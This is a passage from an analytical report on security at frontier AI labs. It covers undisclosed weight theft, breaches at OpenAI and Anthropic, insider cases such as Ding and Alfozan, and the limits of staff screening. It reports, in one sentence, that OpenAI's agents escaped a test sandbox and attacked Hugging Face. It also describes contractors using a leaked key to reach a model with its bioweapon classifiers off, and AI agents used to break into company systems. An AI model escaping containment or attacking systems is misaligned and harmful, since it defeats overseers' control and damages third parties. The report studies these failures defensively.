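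This calculation is rough. Researchers can do other useful work while a training run waits, so the real delay is probably shorter than six weeks. But the calculation counts only the company's lead, and a stolen model could also harm people who have no connection with the company. Because the company doesn't bear most of that harm, it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want, which is an argument for Neuberger's legal minimum.

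### What the absence of a known theft is worth

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, which could be taken as a sign that the labs' defences are good enough. ynet noted that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The survey by Bengio and colleagues, which covers evidence up to December 2025, recorded no confirmed case either.

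How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. The thief makes a copy, so nothing goes missing. A company that discovers the copying may prefer to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that learns of it may want to protect its source.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights, and an 80% chance that any such theft would stay hidden. Out of 100 possible worlds, 24 have a hidden theft, 6 have a theft that became public, and 70 have no theft. If the public has heard of no theft, that rules out only the 6 worlds. A theft has happened in 24 of the remaining 94, so the person's estimate should fall only from 30% to about 26%.

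Other evidence can matter more than the silence. The campaigns to distil Claude count somewhat against a theft, because a Chinese lab that had Claude's weights could have produced the same training material on its own computers, without thousands of fraudulent accounts. If such campaigns are half as likely when the weights have been stolen, the estimate falls from 26% to about 15%. The factor of a half is also a guess. The campaigns could have happened despite a theft, since an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from its country's companies, or the companies might have lacked the chips to run so large a model.

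However, Harris and Harris collected statements that state attackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If such statements are twice as likely when a theft has happened as when none has, they bring the estimate back to 26%.

The 80% combines thefts that a lab fails to notice with thefts that it notices but doesn't disclose. For example, a lab that missed 60% of thefts and disclosed half of the rest would leave 80% hidden. If better monitoring cut the share it missed to 20%, and it still disclosed only half of the rest, 60% would stay hidden. Public silence would then lower the original 30% estimate to about 20%. If the lab also disclosed every theft it found, silence would lower the estimate to about 8%. Better monitoring helps the company detect thefts, but outsiders get most of the benefit only if they can rely on the company to report them.

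## Breaches and access failures at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The company told its employees at a meeting that April and informed its board, but it did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident (*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, 2024, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser).

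The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told Reuters, in a report that NDTV carried in November 2026, that the hacker saw only company-wide channels on Slack, an office messaging service. Those channels still contain much of what a competitor wants to know if employees discuss their newest methods there.

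OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the breach because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another state. Nothing public contradicts that belief, but the FBI is much better able than a software company to find out who a hacker works for, and OpenAI never asked it. Asking would have taken a phone call, while most proposals for state help with security involve large budgets and new powers.

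Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 internal memo about OpenAI's security "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in. OpenAI replied in 2024 that it appreciated his concerns but disagreed with his description of its security, and that the concerns had not led to his dismissal. It added that it had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before he joined, so he knew of it only second-hand.

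### Contractors with access to a restricted model

Anthropic's most prominent access failure involved Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. After an outsider's tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors worked for outside companies that label data for Anthropic, and they used several models that their work did not require.

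The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company said nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks.

Anthropic could end the contractors' access by disabling the key, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights. But two weeks of access is long enough to do damage: DeepSeek's campaign to distil Claude that July lasted no more than two weeks. There is no sign that the contractors attempted anything similar.

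Anthropic found a much larger gap while investigating its contractor platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could not have noticed misuse without going back to the raw transcripts.

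Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons-maker that its safeguards are meant to stop. It wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms in those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine in every million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from testers who were trying to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they noted a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes.

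This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to make a weapon, provided that Claude recognised the dangerous conversations, but a careful person might have split a project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk, but concluded that it probably had other, similar problems it didn't know about. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that hides its failures wouldn't have published any of this.

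### Hacktron and OpenAI's code

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through them, the company's main code repository. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. They began with a weakness in OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software.

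The researchers who broke into OpenAI's code base used Claude, made by OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic. 张 describes in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, how they first tried a version of Claude Opus 4.8 for approved security professionals and failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way in. The release of a rival's model had made an existing weakness in OpenAI's defences exploitable.

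Accounts differ on how much the researchers could have taken. People familiar with the code store told the Journal that it contains algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. OpenAI told Reuters that the store lacks critical details of the models and that much of the most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls. According to both accounts, the store holds no model weights.

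The researchers seem to have taken little. They read some files, stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive, and proposed a harmless edit to a document to prove they had got in. They said they had neither studied nor downloaded the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. OpenAI's review found only "limited read" access to code changes and to information about its private code repositories. The company fixed the problem within 14 hours of Hacktron's report and paid the researchers $6,500.

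Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, initially wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to the New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). He later apologised.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a device that an attacker had already compromised. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said that the report sat in the bounty programme until he wrote to Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. Repeated cases like this would harm a lab that depends on outsiders to find its mistakes, because researchers who expect such treatment have less reason to report flaws.

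### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Cathedral Systems, a security startup then a few months old, reported its own break-in to Anthropic in early October 2026, again through a bounty programme. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software, then set AI agents on the sales and administrative programs that Anthropic buys from other companies. In less than 12 hours the agents found ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post report that made the case public on 26 October.

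Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before the report arrived. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic kept the affected services offline until their suppliers had repaired them, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

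The two companies disagree about almost everything else. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of hiding part of what it did inside the systems, which would break the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

Anthropic and Cathedral each have something to gain. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) observed that a frightening report is the company's best advertising. Cathedral's board includes Marc Andreessen, an investor who had said he assumed China had fully penetrated the American labs. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, is a more detached judge. He reviewed the findings at the Post's request, thought Cathedral had found something big, and said Anthropic could have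 done much better at controlling outside software.

An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration concluded that if a new company could do this, China would have little difficulty. That is persuasive for business systems but a guess for the model weights, because Anthropic guards them separately and Cathedral is not known to have tried to reach them.

### What the intruders reached and who noticed

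| Case | What outsiders reached | What the company said they did not reach | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | Systems for building and storing models | Not public |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Weights, customer data, core networks | Outside tip |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Employee accounts and part of the code | Weights | Hacktron's report |
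| Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack messages, meeting transcripts, personnel and sales data | Weights, source code, customers' conversations | Its own monitoring in part, then Cathedral's report |

None of the four incidents is a known loss of model weights. Infobae explains this by describing each lab as two companies, one that guards its models like a vault and another that pays salaries and holds meetings with the same software as any ordinary business. The intruders came in through the second. Infobae also claims that the vault withstood the 2026 incidents, but Hacktron stopped of its own accord and the contractors wanted only to use the models, so these incidents don't show whether the labs' protections would stop someone trying to steal the weights.

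A lab's everyday systems also contain valuable secrets. When an employee explains a new training method in Slack, that algorithmic insight is outside the protections for the weights. Three of the four cases involved access to places where employees discuss or store such knowledge. The two labs may therefore be losing algorithmic secrets, the kind Aschenbrenner worried about most, without losing their weights.

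Hacktron's researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI and needed less than 72 hours. That sum is well within the budget of the attackers RAND's SL2 should stop, though it leaves out the researchers' pay and years of experience. OpenAI might deserve a rating near SL3 for protecting its weights and still have fallen short of the equivalent of SL2 for its code.

Hacktron used a version of Claude reserved for vetted professionals, but vetting only partly limits access. The security company ThreatDown found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

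The last column of the table isn't enough to judge how often the labs' own monitoring works, because bounty hunters, unlike thieves, report themselves, and companies seldom announce the intruders they stopped. Anthropic's contractors are a better test because they had no reason to reveal what they were doing, and they went unnoticed until somebody else spoke up. In the Cathedral case the monitoring did catch something, but only after the agents had reached the salaries and transcripts.

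These intrusions are stronger evidence that competing labs underinvest in security than that only a state can protect them. As far as anyone knows, no intelligence service took part in them. A company can limit what outside software can access, vet a vendor's staff, compartmentalize its code and call the police without receiving classified briefings.

Older companies have suffered worse breaches by stronger attackers. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal networks on a wide scale. Microsoft was nearly fifty years old and had a far larger security department than any young AI lab.

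Microsoft's breach shows that age and experience are not enough to keep a state out. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is uneven because their known intruders were individuals or tiny companies, so it doesn't show that Microsoft would have let Hacktron in. The government's own defences also failed to protect it, because federal agencies relied on a supplier just as Anthropic relied on its sales software.

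### Warnings from OpenAI's employees

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

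The shared repository's size and untidiness may once have protected it, because a human intruder would have struggled to find anything in it. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so the arrangement became more dangerous even though no one at OpenAI changed it.

A second weakness, according to three of Reuters' sources, was that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. They said employees often altered the tools to suit their work and OpenAI did not always check the changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face.

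Frenkel and colleagues found that two employees had written to executives months before that attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed. The Times had seen the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than later recollections.

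Current and former employees who speak to reporters are not a random sample, and some of Reuters' sources may be the same people who spoke to the Times or, earlier, to Harris and Harris. But the accounts agree on the central point that managers knew of weaknesses and put speed first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, said publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. Aschenbrenner described the same trade-off and thought only common rules could remove it.

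OpenAI denied neglect. It told the Times that it takes security reports seriously and acted at once on the flaws that outside researchers had found, but recognised "a need to move faster". It told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it had restricted access to sensitive work and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The last two statements describe current practice, so they are compatible with the employees' accounts of the past.

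### How OpenAI tightened its security

OpenAI's first large tightening of security became public in July 2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, drawing partly on the Financial Times, reported that the company had introduced fingerprint scans, developed sensitive projects on offline computers, and adopted "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it. The effort reportedly sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model that January, though OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

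Tenting is a form of compartmentalisation that resembles the formal lists of authorised people RAND's researchers later recommended for ISL3. It also had the drawback they expected, frustrating some teams and slowing their collaboration. Yet a year later, a few employees' accounts were enough to open a repository that covered many projects. OpenAI had apparently compartmentalised its most sensitive work but not its shared code, which would fit what both the company and its employees said.

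OpenAI tightened security a second time after the attack on Hugging Face and Hacktron's break-in. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people used the company's own models to help examine over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

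That figure shows both how fast OpenAI can act and how much work had been waiting. The company began by gathering security findings it already had, so it probably knew about at least some of the 53 beforehand. Its engineers also found that some fixes they had approved were not yet running on all its machines, so an attacker could still have used flaws that were recorded as fixed.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the Journal that the company had found and fixed several serious problems. Employees told the Times that he and Stuckey had made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. In *The Defender's Window*, written that August, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. He said that AI now examines almost all security alerts before a person does, and that people remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. In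 its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also promised stricter access controls across its research systems and regular automated testing of them. These measures would address the complaint about unreviewed tools if the company keeps them up.

In November, after Reuters asked for comment on the employees' warnings, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". A sprint fixes the flaws that exist at the time, but employees' changes to their tools and suppliers' software updates can introduce new ones. The regular reviews therefore matter more, but the only evidence for them so far is OpenAI's own word.

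## How AI companies vet staff and guard against insiders

OpenAI's engineers can close 53 security holes in a day, but those fixes do not stop an insider, who already has a login, a badge and a reason to be in the building.

Some insiders apply for a job in order to steal. Constantin reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, said people seeking work "under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Others join honestly and turn against the company years later, after a quarrel, a better offer or a threat. The same filing warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Identity and background checks may expose an impostor, but they can't show whether an honest applicant will later decide to steal.

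### Why screening catches so few insiders

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom intend to steal from it, and it screens everyone with a check that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees. The check would flag four thieves and about 50 honest employees, so only about 7% of the people flagged would be thieves. If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 honest employees and still employ one thief.

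The check does badly because thieves are rare. If 500 of the 5,000 employees were thieves, the same check would flag 400 of them and 45 honest people, so about nine in ten of the people flagged would be thieves.

A second, independent check of the 54 suspects would clear nearly all the honest ones. If it were as accurate as the first, it would leave about three thieves and an average of 0.5 honest people under suspicion. But nearly two of the five thieves would have passed at least one check, so accusing only people who fail both would let more thieves through than using the first check alone.

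This assumes that the five already meant to steal when the lab checked them. If only one of them did when hired, a check at hiring would catch 0.8 thieves on average. Repeating the check every few years would help catch the other four, but each round would produce more false alarms.

These numbers are invented because labs don't publish real ones. According to Mint, Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a rule of thumb, and his firm sells services to address the problem. If labs have fewer insiders than he suggests, an even larger share of the people flagged by screening will be innocent.

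### Linwei Ding at Google

A check at hiring could have done little to prevent the best-documented insider case at an AI company. Linwei Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he began stealing AI secrets three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him.

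Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom networking card. The trade secrets in the case were all know-how about the machines that train models, not model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

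Google had several chances to notice that one of its engineers was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he never told Google about his ties to a Chinese company that had offered him a job or to the one he founded in 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office. He uploaded files for about a year. At the trial, his lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors had access to much of the material, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reported. The jury rejected this defence, but if the claim is accurate, it is a fair criticism of Google, which had to trust everyone with access.

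In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as the crime requires. Ding had applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting talent, but only in late 2023, after the uploads. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

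On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he now called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in compensation and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

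As things stand, Ding is therefore convicted of theft but not of espionage. This weakens the case as evidence of Chinese espionage, and also weakens the argument that the state adds a valuable safeguard that companies can't, the threat of prison. The state did punish him, but with less than a year in prison, more than four years after the copying began. An engineer who expects to found a company on stolen designs might accept that risk. The judge's word "feeble" also reflects badly on Google, because a disorganised amateur took what he wanted from a company with a large and experienced security department.

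### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 28 September 2026, someone hid an audio recorder in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. The recorder drew power from the television's USB port. OpenAI found it two days later, worked out which employee was probably responsible and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI had not told the FBI about the break-in of early 2023.

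On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with unlawfully intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

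According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had sorted them by date, renamed them by subject and made AI transcripts of some. His phone held a photograph of a document, marked confidential, that set out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. According to an earlier court filing that NDTV described, a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

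In a separate filing three days earlier, his lawyer had argued that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had let investigators search his phone. Prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The next day the government asked for him to be returned to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*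 reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

Whatever the trial decides about Alfozan, finding a hidden recorder within two days reflects well on OpenAI's defences. But if someone planted it on 28 September, it can't have made recordings throughout the month, so on the prosecutors' account the eavesdropping went on for weeks by some other means before anyone noticed.

According to the filing that NDTV described, Alfozan also used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Without the tool, he would have had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why an engineer wanted to know. RAND's researchers had warned that such tools could reveal one team's secrets to another, but here the information was about executives' movements, which someone planning to approach or record them would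 need.

### Approaches, bribes and job offers

OpenAI's security training includes a story about a spy who brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. According to Mint, the company also warns staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and people who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Employees learn to leave clothing with the company's logo at the office, fit privacy screens to their laptops and wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings.

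A training scenario is evidence only of what a security department fears, but there are a few public cases of outsiders buying access inside technology companies. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom, and he went to prison for 42 months. Constantin also mentioned a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

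A competitor can usually gain a lab's knowledge by hiring its staff. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees who changed companies took confidential files with them, and xAI made a similar claim when it sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI. Even if a court orders former employees to return files, they still know the training methods they learned. California, where most of the leading labs are based, also doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

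The weeks before a resignation deserve particular attention. Ding downloaded his stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. A company can review what a departing employee has copied, but it learns about the departure only when the employee announces it.

### What a private employer may ask

Governments can question applicants for security clearances in detail about their relatives, debts and foreign travel, and some agencies use lie detectors. American law allows private companies to do much less.

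Companies usually check an applicant's past by buying a report from a background-screening firm. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must first tell the applicant in a separate written notice and get written permission, though it can decline to hire anyone who refuses. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. This lets honest applicants dispute mistakes, but it could also show an impostor which part of their story failed. The Act has looser rules for existing employees whom the company suspects of misconduct. An outside investigator can look into them without asking permission first, and the company has to give them a summary only if it acts on the findings.

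The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. One exception covers a company investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage. The company may ask an employee to take the test if the employee had access to what was lost and there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it can't fire anyone based on the result alone. OpenAI could probably have used this exception once it had found the recorder, but no lab can use it to screen thousands of recruits. That may matter little, since any test with a modest error rate would accuse far more honest employees than thieves.

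The third statute, section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, bars employers with at least four workers from refusing to hire, or dismissing, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because they aren't US citizens. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of qualifying. People on temporary work visas don't have it, although the Civil Rights Act bars larger employers from discriminating against anyone over national origin. An employer may prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but candidates are seldom exactly equal.

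Ding was a permanent resident when he began copying files, and Alfozan is one too. A citizens-only rule would keep such people out, but a lab that adopted one on its own initiative would probably break the law. The statute makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. The government can therefore give companies more legal power over whom they employ without taking them over, though that power may not be worth using.

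### Foreign researchers and the letter of 12 June

Foreign nationals make up a large part of the labs' workforce, but there is no reliable public count. Mint reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many of them and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. This is consistent with the double-digit percentage of Chinese researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues gave.

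An authoritarian government can threaten a foreign employee's relatives at home, so even an employee who dislikes that government may give in to it. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) included employees pressured into spying by their home countries in its list of threats to AI developers. Several Trump administration officials have gone further and alleged that some Chinese employees of American technology companies share secrets with Beijing.

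Excluding everyone from abroad would still be a very inaccurate form of screening. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees are foreign nationals and, in the worst case, all five malicious insiders are among them. Excluding the whole group would remove 995 honest people to stop five thieves, whereas the imperfect check described earlier caught four and wrongly flagged about 50. The lab would lose the future work of the 995, and some of them would take their knowledge to competitors abroad, including in China. If any of the five thieves were American, the exclusion would miss them.

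On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

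The letter was poorly suited to guarding against insiders. Fable 5 was a public product, so for 18 days the restriction kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from using a model that a spy could previously have used through an ordinary account. The department's export rules also don't normally count permanent residents as foreign persons. If the letter followed that definition, it would not have covered Ding or Alfozan. The letter showed how quickly the government can change who may work on a model, and how little warning a lab may get.

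The commentary in Homeland Security Newswire noted that the settlement applied only to those two models and that any lab could receive a similar letter about its next one. It also cited a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry opposition had kept the idea out of an executive order that month. A researcher with offers from several countries may consider such reports even if no ban follows.

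The commentary instead proposes vetting foreign employees according to the risk of what they can access. Existing export law partly supports this. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon may see information that companies are forbidden to share with foreigners, while a colleague who uses the same model to write advertisements will not. If a lab published a rule based on roles, staff would know in advance which checks applied to them. The rule would miss American insiders unless the lab applied the same checks to citizens in those roles, which the citizenship statute does not prohibit.

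### What a company can do after hiring

Companies have much more freedom to act once people work for them. They can decide who sees what, require a second person's approval and monitor their own systems. Two of these measures work without anyone having to guess who is dishonest.

Limiting access reduces the number of people a lab has to trust. Suppose 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees are thieves and 50 employees can reach the model weights. If the thieves are scattered at random, the chance that at least one has access is about 5%. The real chance is higher, because a determined thief will try to get one of those 50 jobs. But a small group is also more practical to vet. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest people produces about 50 false alarms among 5,000 employees and, on average, 0.5 among 50. The lab could use long interviews and repeated checks for the small group and ordinary checks for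 everyone else.

Anthropic requires approval by two people for access to its weights, which stops a lone thief unless the other person is dishonest or careless. If five of 5,000 staff are thieves, the chance that one thief's randomly chosen approver is another thief is less than one in 1,000. Carelessness matters more, because if approvers accept one request in ten without reading it, a patient thief needs only about ten attempts.

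Monitoring can catch employees who were honest when they joined but later became a threat. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insiders, told the Journal that companies have traditionally verified who someone is and then trusted whatever they do afterwards. But monitoring also produces false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged one employee in 1,000 each working day, a company of 5,000 would get five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. Guards and analysts who get used to dismissing them may also dismiss a real threat.

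Another Google case shows the value and limits of monitoring. In February 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, over documents about processor security, cryptography and other technologies, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The case has not gone to trial, and all three are presumed innocent. According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google's files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement saying she had not shared confidential information outside the company.

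Prosecutors say the copying continued. Ghandali and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, allegedly still had Google's files on their own devices and spent months photographing hundreds of screens that showed confidential information from Google and from his employer. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer. Software that monitors for unusual transfers cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone. Ding's uploads, which continued for about a year until that spring, suggest that Google's systems also missed transfers they could have detected.

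Physical restrictions can help guard against cameras and recorders. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. Constantin reported that OpenAI has put turnstiles in its offices and moved meeting rooms for outsiders into a separate area. RAND's researchers recommend banning personal devices from sensitive AI research.

Monitoring employees raises problems besides false alarms. An American company can generally log what its staff do on its own computers, especially if it tells them. But it can't secretly record their conversations just because it owns the room, since the eavesdropping law prosecutors used against Alfozan also applies to employers. A company hunting for leaks can also mistake a critic for a leaker, as Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did with him. The employees who warned OpenAI's managers about weak security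 used their inside knowledge in a way the company should want. Some of them might have kept quiet if they had expected the monitoring team to treat them as suspects.

### Hiring from the intelligence services

In March 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". He mainly advised companies to list their sensitive data and who had access to it, and said the FBI's regional offices would brief them on the threats they faced.

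The leading labs have since begun hiring people who did this work for the government. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in June 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has an advisory council that includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and has hired from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insiders, but gave no results that outsiders could check.

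The hiring research firm Revelio Labs described counter-intelligence jobs at frontier AI companies as a new phenomenon, according to *Help wanted*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, well above government salaries. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, said demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. The labs can evidently hire a good deal of government expertise, and they may be drawing some of it away from the agencies that would otherwise protect them.

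ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, is an example of how a mature company guards against insiders. It has built an Intelligence Fusion Centre and in 2024 hired a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence. It recently advertised for an officer in Taiwan to look for espionage, sabotage and terrorism by insiders, and asked for at least ten years' experience in counter-intelligence. Foreign states were targeting ASML long before ChatGPT was released, so the AI labs are copying defences that another industry took years to build.

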